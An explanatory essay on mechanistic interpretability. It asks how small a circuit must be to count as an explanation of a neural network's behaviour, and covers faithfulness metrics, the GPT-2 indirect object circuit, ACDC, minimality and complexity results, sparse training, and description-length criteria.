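# How small a mechanism must be to explain what a neural network does

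## Circuits, and why the whole network is not an explanation of itself

Mechanistic interpretability studies the inside of trained neural networks to work out how they produce their outputs. Training, rather than a programmer, produces the procedure that a language model follows. It adjusts the model's weights, millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good enough, and the procedure lies somewhere in those numbers. Researchers can read every weight exactly, rerun any computation and change any value halfway through. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this to a physicist being able to measure and move every atom at will, and point out that such access still isn't understanding.

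The research usually yields a circuit, a part of the network that produces some behaviour with the rest switched off. It is less clear what makes a circuit an explanation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field doesn't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. The standard test for circuits is also awkward because the whole network always passes it.

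### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Layer by layer, components read from the stream and add their results back into it. These components are attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives weight to certain earlier positions and copies a transformed version of the information there. MLPs work on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

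Every component adds its output to the same stream, so each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs. Researchers can therefore redraw the model as a computational graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads and one MLP each. The graph has only 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output), but it has many edges because each head gets three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together set which positions the head reads from, and a value, which sets what it copies. If the same computation were drawn with a single input per head, the graph would have 11,611 edges.

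A circuit is a subgraph of this graph claimed to produce a given behaviour. What it can contain depends on the granularity, meaning what counts as one node. Heads and MLPs are the most common choice, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) also lists circuits of whole layers, single neurons and learned features, which are directions in the activations that a separate algorithm picks out. None of these is obviously right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) warns that networks do not divide naturally into heads, neurons or layers, though those units are convenient.

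### Switching off the rest

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, meaning they replace the excluded components' outputs with other values. They have to choose those values.

Zero ablation sends zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones, so the model can break for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Mean ablation sends a component's average over some set of reference prompts. It removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant. Resampling sends the value that the component had on a different prompt, often a "corrupted" one that keeps the form of the original but changes the answer. In Hanna and colleagues' version, the input to each node is a sum over its incoming edges of

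i · z + (1 − i) · z′

where z is the sending component's output in the current run, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and i is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for all others.

The choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Suppose the behaviour is picking the right name to finish a sentence. Zero ablation destroys the signal that a name comes next, so the circuit must include the components that produce that signal. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the signal, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the ablation is specified.

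Faithfulness measures how well the circuit does under this treatment. Take some score for the behaviour, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Let b be the full model's score on clean prompts, b′ its score on corrupted prompts, and m the circuit's score on clean prompts with everything else ablated. Then

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

A value of 1 means that the circuit scores the same as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted run. Values above 1 and below 0 are possible. The formula doesn't define a passing score; Hanna and colleagues aim for 0.85. The formula compares only outputs, so a circuit could reach the same answers as the full model by different internal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate this behavioural faithfulness from a stricter kind that also compares the intermediate steps.

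### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, November 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model, which performs one small task in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, it ranked the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two. To do the task, it is enough to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

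Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced the values along chosen paths with values from a sentence with three unrelated names. They looked for paths where this sharply changed the logit difference, then traced which earlier heads fed into the heads they had found. This gave them 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role |
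|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Look from the second "John" back to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route, through the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
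| Negative name mover | 2 | Push the output away from the name they look at |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over name moving after an ablation of the name movers |

Ablating all three name movers unexpectedly reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, the backups, changed what they did to compensate. These backups also make the figure of 26 heads less exact than it looks. Wang and colleagues included eight of them because those eight had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

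They set three tests for the result. F(C) is the average logit difference when only circuit C is running, and F(M) is the same average for the full model.

A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. (This percentage divides by the full model's score alone. The formula above gives nearly the same number, because on this task a corrupted prompt can leave the two names about equally likely, which puts b′ near zero.) The 87% depends on how the circuit is tested. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges rather than whole heads, which fits the claimed circuit better, the median was well above 100%.

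The completeness test checks whether a circuit is missing backup heads. If the same set of heads K is removed from the circuit C and the full model M, the two should still behave alike, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K inside the circuit. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads gave small gaps. But the circuit failed the test under a greedy search, which built K one node at a time to make the gap as large as possible and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

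Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary nodes. For every node v, there should be some set of nodes K such that removing v after K noticeably changes the score. Every head passed this test, some with an effect of only about 1% of the full model's score.

Wang and colleagues also tried a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backups, the negative heads and a few weaker ones. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, at least as good as that of the circuit twice its size. Random and group-wise removals showed that it was less complete, but the greedy search broke both circuits about equally badly. Faithfulness alone therefore gave no reason to prefer the larger circuit. The reason was a judgement that an explanation should include the backups.

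At the time this was, to its authors' knowledge, the largest end-to-end attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model. A later essay, *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, calls it a very complex circuit for a simple behaviour, made of more than two dozen entire heads with 64 channels each, and with the MLPs left unexplained. The essay contrasts it with newer circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity, though those come from models specially trained to be sparse.

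### Two limits

If the circuit includes every edge, every i in the sum is 1, nothing is ablated, m equals b, and faithfulness is exactly 1. Completeness is also perfect, because removing K from the circuit is the same as removing K from the model. The full graph does better than the 26 heads on both tests, but we learn nothing new from it. In *Sparsify*, Sharkey (2024) compares this to asking for a mechanistic explanation of a network and hearing someone read out its weights. Every number would be correct, but the listener would understand the network no better than before.

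If the circuit is empty instead, every i is 0, m equals b′, and faithfulness is 0. This is the smallest possible circuit, but it accounts for none of the behaviour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a toy model whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The full circuit {A, B} reproduces the model exactly, and {A} or {B} alone also gives the right output for every input. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong when X is 1. Faithfulness therefore rules out the empty circuit but does not distinguish among the other three. It also does not rule out padding. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit stays faithful when you add a variable that contributes nothing to the output.

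Requiring a circuit to be minimal often rules out the full graph, but not always. Niels and Iván, two researchers who examined Wang and colleagues' definitions on toy cases, describe a model in which node A does the whole task while two other nodes output constants, +1 and −1, that cancel. Removing only one of them makes the output wrong, so each node passes the minimality test, and the full model counts as faithful, complete and minimal even though A alone would do. Merging the two constant nodes into one changes only the granularity, not the computation, yet the full model is then no longer minimal. There are stronger forms of minimality. The strongest, which *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls cardinal minimality, requires that no smaller faithful circuit exist.

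Researchers can also evaluate circuits at several sizes instead of choosing one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has each method produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and scores the area under the resulting curve of faithfulness against size. This is a sensible way to compare methods, since a good one reaches high faithfulness with a small circuit, but it doesn't determine which of the circuits, if any, is the explanation.

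### What "small" measures

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on what a small circuit is. The circuit of Wang and colleagues shows how much measures of size can differ. They give its size as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, because most of their heads matter only at one place in the sentence. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents the same circuit as 963 edges. The circuit's share of the model's weights can be calculated from the architecture. Each head has four matrices of 768 by 64 numbers, or 196,608 weights, and Mueller and colleagues list the model at 117 million.

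| Unit | In the circuit | In the network | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 26 | 144 | 18% |
| Edges | 963 | 32,491 | 3% |
| Weights inside the 26 heads | 5.1 million | 117 million | 4% |
| Weights left running during the test | 94 million | 117 million | 80% |

The last row needs explaining because Wang and colleagues never ablated the MLPs, the embeddings or the normalisation steps, though they found that the model cannot do the task with every MLP after the first knocked out. They switched off only the 118 heads outside the circuit, which hold about a fifth of the weights. The parts listed in the circuit therefore make up 4% of the network, but 80% of the network was on when the circuit passed its test.

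Different measures of size can also rank two circuits in opposite orders. One MLP in GPT-2 Small has about as many weights as 24 heads, so a circuit of one MLP has fewer parts than a circuit of ten heads but more than twice as many weights. Edge counts also depend on convention. The scoring rules in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) treat a node as equivalent to all of its outgoing edges. Geng and colleagues converted a benchmark circuit of 30 edges into a form that kept every outgoing edge of its nodes, and the count rose to 587.

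Description length, the number of bits needed to state something in an agreed code, is a different measure again. Specifying which 26 of the 144 heads belong to the circuit takes about 95 bits. Writing out their weights at 32 bits each takes about 160 million. The three-step procedure for finding the name fits in a sentence that mentions no heads. All three are descriptions of "the circuit", but their lengths vary by a factor of more than a million because they describe different things.

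Researchers have given five main answers to what a circuit needs, besides faithfulness, to count as an explanation. The first is that it must be the smallest part of the network that suffices, a condition Hanna and colleagues include in their definition of a circuit. The second is that it must give a shorter description, though *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) leaves open what should be described. The third is that knowing the mechanism must shorten a proof about the network's behaviour or make that behaviour less surprising. The fourth is that there must be an alignment map, a function that translates the network's internal states into the variables of a simpler algorithm, so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. The fifth is that the right size depends on the question, so Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability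 Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test against the phenomenon that needs explaining.

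## The view that a mechanism explains when it is the smallest part that suffices

The most direct way to rule out the whole network as the explanation is to prefer smaller circuits. On this view, many parts of a network may each be able to produce a behaviour on their own, and the smallest of them is the explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes this preference as a common convention in the field.

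A good argument for this view is that finding a cause usually means separating what matters from what happens to be nearby. If a circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" also contained a head that closes brackets, the circuit could still be faithful, but readers would wrongly conclude that the head helps choose names. When removing any part breaks the circuit, every part contributes to the behavior, and researchers know where to intervene.

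People can also inspect only a few parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, spent about a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, and their best-known one has 12 nodes. They contrast this with an earlier method whose circuits had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges, which is too many for anyone to check by hand.

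Finally, size is a number, so a computer can minimise it. A program can delete parts of the network and test whether the rest still works, although deciding what an attention head is for takes judgement.

### Removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for circuits, which researchers had been doing by hand. Its algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), takes a computational graph, prompts that bring out the behaviour, corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold τ.

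1. Start with the full graph as the circuit.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input, taking each node's incoming edges one by one.
3. Cut the edge by sending the value from the corrupted prompt along it.
4. Measure how far the circuit's predictions now are from the full model's, using the KL divergence. This is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
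5. If the cut raised the divergence by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

The edges left at the end are the circuit, and a higher τ generally gives a smaller one.

An early test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges included all five types of component in their circuit. In 2023 this was good evidence that a program could take over the most tedious part of finding a circuit.

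ACDC also had trouble recovering the negative name movers on the indirect object task. It never found these heads when Conmy and colleagues scored circuits by logit difference, and it found them only at very small thresholds when they used KL divergence. One would expect this from a search for the smallest part that suffices, since a circuit doesn't need heads that make its score worse. Results also depended on the ablation. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted values but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

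In the later paper *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues treat the choice of edges as an optimisation problem, because they found existing search algorithms inefficient and the faster approximations inaccurate.

### Four meanings of "smallest"

A search that removes one part at a time can stop well short of the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how with a toy network of six nodes. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the nodes compute

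v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. Removing a node means setting it to 0. A circuit is faithful only if it outputs x₂ for every input.

| Form of minimality | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Example | Nodes |
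|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one node whose removal breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} | 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any nodes, alone or together, breaks it | {v₂, v₄} | 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | {v₁} | 1 |

The three-node circuit computes x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁, which is x₂. Removing any one node gives a wrong answer, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which gives the right one. The two-node circuit computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), which is also x₂, and neither of its nodes can do this alone. It is still twice as large as it needs to be, because v₁ alone computes x₂.

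The paper's five-node example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal doesn't quite fit. Removing any one of the five nodes changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal by the paper's own definition. The full network is a better example, because removing v₁ changes its output but removing v₆ does not.

If an algorithm like ACDC tries to remove the six nodes one at a time, it removes only v₆, whatever order it tries them in. It is left with five nodes, although one would be enough.

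The search gets stuck because adding a node to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as when {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. If adding nodes never did this (a property called monotonicity), a single pass would always end at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one, and take a node that is in the final circuit but not in the smaller one. When the search tested that node, the whole smaller circuit was still present, so removing the node would have left a faithful circuit, and the search would have removed it.

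Adding components to a real circuit doesn't reliably make it match the model more closely either. On the indirect object task, the 26-head circuit matched the model less closely than the naive 13-head circuit did.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

The stronger forms of minimality take many more tests. The following counts apply the growth rates from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* to GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges. A binary search removes edges in large blocks and narrows down to a point where one more removal breaks the circuit. It finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 15 tests. One pass over the edges takes 32,491 tests. Repeating the pass until no single edge can be removed without breaking the circuit guarantees local minimality, but could take up to 528 million tests. Checking every possible circuit would take 2 to the power of 32,491 tests.

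A better algorithm might avoid that last number, but probably not in every case. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the problem for multilayer perceptrons with single neurons as nodes. They showed that deciding whether a network contains a circuit below a given size that suffices for one given input is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem is in a class that researchers believe is harder still.

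Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in shallow networks, and accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, but that quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find. They argue that because ACDC runs quickly, it is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem and is suited instead to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this helps explain why published circuits contain unnecessary parts and why results vary so much with the settings.

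These are worst-case results. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Researchers can also translate the one-input problem into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist. Still, the "minimal" circuit that a paper reports in a language model is normally just the smallest one the search found.

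### Circuits that come with a proof

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, which doesn't show how it behaves on the inputs in between. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses proofs to cover those inputs too. Its method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, then checks whether any small change to a batch of images could make their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. The search still removes one component at a time, but it keeps a removal only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays within that tolerance.

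The table compares these circuits with ones the same search found by sampling. Sizes are averages over 100 batches. They are counted in neurons for the digits and, for the rest, in convolutional filters, which are the pattern detectors of an image network.

| Images | Size when sampled | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Size when certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
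| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Fewer than half of the sampled circuits proved valid, and on TaxiNet fewer than a tenth did. The certified circuits are all valid by construction and are only slightly larger. The sampled circuits were therefore smaller partly because they covered fewer inputs, and "the smallest circuit" has no fixed meaning unless the inputs it must cover are specified.

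The method can also cover ablation values. A circuit can pass when zeros or averages replace the missing components but fail with other values those components could take. When the verifier checks a range of such values along with the range of inputs, faithfulness becomes monotonic under certain conditions, and the one-pass search then guarantees a subset-minimal circuit.

Sometimes a circuit can be proven to be the smallest possible. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the full network. When faithfulness is monotonic, a faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest circuit. Listing every blocking set would take too long, but listing those with up to three members gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some runs the one-pass search found a circuit of that size, so no faithful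 circuit could be smaller.

All of this concerns small image classifiers from a verification competition. Verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers are still hard to verify, and nobody has certified a circuit in a large language model this way.

### Training a network to have small circuits

ACDC and the certified search both work on a network that has already been trained. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead changed the training to make the circuits smaller. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after each update they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. The network starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls over the first half of training until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, the individual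 numbers that make up the residual stream. This discourages the network from spreading one concept over many channels.

Their nodes are single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight. Even one neuron that reads one channel and writes to another counts as three nodes and two edges.

They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. One is whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. Another is whether a variable is a set or a string, which decides whether ".add" or "+=" should follow it. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit by minimising

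task loss + c · (number of nodes kept),

where c sets how much each extra node costs. Every node has an adjustable number attached and stays in the circuit while that number is positive. Nodes outside the circuit are frozen at their average over the training data. The circuit has to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit, the model became much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Sparser weights made the models less capable, but enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and its circuits smaller.

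The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and a reader can follow all of it. An early MLP has one neuron that responds to any opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal selects the matching quote. The main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

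The circuit for counting brackets was a harder test. It determines whether a list should close with "]" or "]]". One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Averaging is a poor way to count, so Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list with "]]", and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model writes only "]". The unpruned model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

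These predicted mistakes are the paper's best evidence that the small circuits explain something, because they occurred on inputs that weren't used to choose the circuit. But the prediction came from knowing that the head takes an average. The circuit's small size only made this easier to notice, which fits the paper's description of circuit size as "only a proxy for interpretability". A pruned circuit may also not be the one the model normally uses, and some pruned circuits are misleading.

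The examples are also favourable, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and removed some leftover nodes by hand. Their diagram of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The account also leaves out 59 other channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 edges.

The larger problem is scale. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists both limits a year later. One way around them is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between their internal states. In a first trial, changing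 the sparse model's quote-type channel and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to write a single quote. This result falls far short of explaining a frontier model, and Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse training to produce such a model.

### Single weights

If small circuits are readable because their parts are simple, the parts should also make sense outside the chosen tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on individual weights. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

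To test a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. This had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and switching the weight on everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because otherwise a rule that always applied would pass. They then repeated the test on ten fresh samples.

In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed reliably, as did 9.6% in a second sparse model. In two dense models, only 1.5% and 0.4% passed. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31%. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual parts more understandable, although most of the nonzero weights still failed. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

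### No threshold, and no measure of the parts

We can rank two faithful circuits by size, but size alone doesn't determine how small a circuit must be to explain anything. The usual cut-offs depend on other choices. ACDC users must set a threshold, τ, and Gao and colleagues chose a target loss of 0.15 and found that more accurate circuits needed more edges. Even with a fixed target, the smallest circuit for a difficult behaviour could meet the strictest definition of minimality and still have a million parts, too many for anyone to understand.

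Counting parts also ignores how complicated each part is. If someone draws the entire network as a single node, that node is a faithful circuit with only one part, so it is cardinally minimal. A preference for small circuits therefore rules out the whole network only once researchers have agreed on a reasonable granularity.

Very fine nodes reduce this problem but do not remove it. The bracket circuit stores nesting depth in the strength of one channel, so a full explanation has to cover the signal's strength as well as when it is on. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also took apart a neuron that detects numbers and found that some of its nine incoming weights responded to one-digit numbers and others to numbers of two or three digits. A node count treats that neuron as one part, the same as a neuron with a single incoming weight, but it would add more to a count in bits.

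## The view that a mechanism explains when it shortens the description

Another way to judge an explanation is by its length in bits. On this view, a mechanism explains a behaviour if stating the mechanism and using it to describe the behaviour takes fewer bits in total than describing the behaviour without it.

The idea comes from statistics. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, introduces it with three sequences of 10,000 zeros and ones. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third looks irregular but has about four times as many zeros as ones, and a code that exploits this needs only about 7,200 bits. Any regularity lets us shorten the description, so the number of bits we save measures how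 much regularity we have found.

Minimum description length (MDL) turns this into a rule for choosing between hypotheses. The best explanation is the one that minimises

L(explanation) + L(behaviour given explanation),

where L is a length in bits. This is a two-part code, and someone who receives both parts can reconstruct the behaviour exactly. L(explanation) is the cost of stating the explanation, and L(behaviour given explanation) is the cost of correcting its mistakes. If the explanation gives an outcome probability p, that outcome costs −log₂ p bits, so an outcome that was nearly certain costs almost nothing and an unexpected one costs a lot.

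In 99.3% of the 100,000 sentences from the indirect object task, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Suppose a colleague already has the sentences, and we want to tell them which of the two names got the higher probability in each.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| "It prefers the name that occurs once" | about 300 | about 6,000 | about 6,300 |
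| A copy of the network | 3.7 billion | 0 | 3.7 billion |

Without an explanation, the description must list every answer the network gives. A copy of the network makes that list unnecessary, but the copy is enormous. The one-line rule is short and also removes the need for the list.

But the rule gives the shortest description without mentioning any part of the network. The 26-head circuit has 160 million bits of weights, so on these sentences it does worse than no explanation at all. When only the outputs have to be described, MDL favours a good summary of the behaviour over a mechanism. Researchers who apply MDL to mechanisms therefore also require the description to cover something inside the network, such as its activations or weights.

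### Naming the parts and describing them

A description of a circuit has to name the parts and also state what they do. The naming is surprisingly cheap. ACDC's circuit for comparing years has 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges. If our colleague has a diagram of the whole network, picking out those 68 edges takes about 700 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 68 edges from 32,000. Picking out 16,000 edges takes about 32,000 bits, or one yes-or-no answer per edge. Picking out all of them takes no bits, because there is only one way to do it. (Stating how many edges the circuit has adds about 15 bits in each case.)

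By this measure, the whole network is the circuit with the shortest description. A large circuit takes many bits to specify only if we must also describe what its parts do. Suppose, for illustration, that describing the parts takes 100 bits per edge.

| Edges kept | Bits to name them | Bits to describe them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 700 | 6,800 | 7,500 |
| 16,000 | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
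| 32,000 | 0 | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |

The small circuit now has a much shorter explanation, but only because every edge needs its own description. If a thousand edges all did the same job, one description would cover them all. The larger circuit could then have the shorter explanation, so this view differs from a preference for fewer parts.

### Faithfulness as a constraint

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to turn description length into a general standard for mechanistic explanations. They represent a model as a diagram of boxes and wires, and specify what each box computes. The same network can be drawn as a single box, with a box for each attention head, or with boxes for parts that an algorithm has found. An interpretation attaches terms that people understand to the boxes, and these terms must agree with what the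 boxes compute.

Ordinary MDL allows a few more errors in exchange for a simpler hypothesis. Gauderis and colleagues see no need for this trade when explaining a neural network, because researchers know its weights exactly and there is no noise in the data. They set a tolerance for error and look for the least complex explanation that stays within it. The tolerance applies to every box separately, so a reader must be able to use each box's explanation to reconstruct what that box computes. Neither "a mathematical function", which is true of any box, nor the one-line rule about names meets this requirement.

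They measure complexity as a sum of two costs:

representation complexity + interpretation complexity.

Representation complexity is the number of bits it takes to write down the diagram and the contents of each box. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits it takes to state how those contents translate into human terms. A computer can calculate representation complexity once someone has chosen a code, but interpretation complexity depends on what the reader already knows.

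One worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. Describing each weight takes 8 bits, and describing each box or wire takes 16. The classifier takes 2,096 bits to describe as a single box, and 1,824 as a diagram with separate boxes for animal and colour that both read from a shared box. The colour box doesn't need the shared box, and removing that connection shortens the description to 1,744 bits. This last diagram, which separates the two tasks, is the shortest of the three descriptions.

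Redrawing a diagram can also make it harder to read. Under the paper's parsimony criterion, a shorter diagram therefore gives a better explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation.

Gauderis and colleagues prove that the sum of the two costs is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation. Anyone who has the diagram, the contents of the boxes and the translation into human terms can work out the explanation, so it can't contain more information than those three together. If length means the length of the shortest program, the limit holds only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. The parsimony criterion follows from the definitions by simple algebra, but it compares upper limits, and lowering an upper limit doesn't guarantee a shorter explanation.

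A further result is that every shorter diagram passes the criterion if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. The proof is easy because this condition assumes most of what one would like to know. The hope that such codes exist rests on an unproven conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable model. None of the formal results depend on the conjecture, but it is the main reason to expect that a computer searching for short descriptions will find readable ones.

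### Choosing features by description length

Researchers had already used description length to choose sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a long list of features, nearly all zero on any given input, then reconstructs the activations from that list. Researchers usually try to keep the number of active features low, but making it as low as possible gives every input its own feature, which amounts to memorising the data.

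Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count bits instead. If k out of D features are active, and the strength of each takes B bits, then describing one token's activations takes at most about

k · (B + log₂ D)

bits, where log₂ D is the cost of naming a feature. The table applies this to one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 7 bits for each value. Raw activations need no names, because all of them are sent in a fixed order.

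| Description of one token's activations | Values sent | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | 5,376 |
| Autoencoder with 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, but this figure comes from multiplying B by log₂ D, whereas the paper's formula adds them. The autoencoder still has the shortest description, although the comparison slightly favors it because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods lose nothing.

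These counts leave out the dictionary, which lists the direction in the activations that each feature stands for. At 8 bits per number, a dictionary of 25,000 features takes about 154 million bits, so the autoencoder saves bits overall only after about 39,000 tokens, which is easy to reach. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text would be too large to write out, so memorisation fails badly once the dictionary is included.

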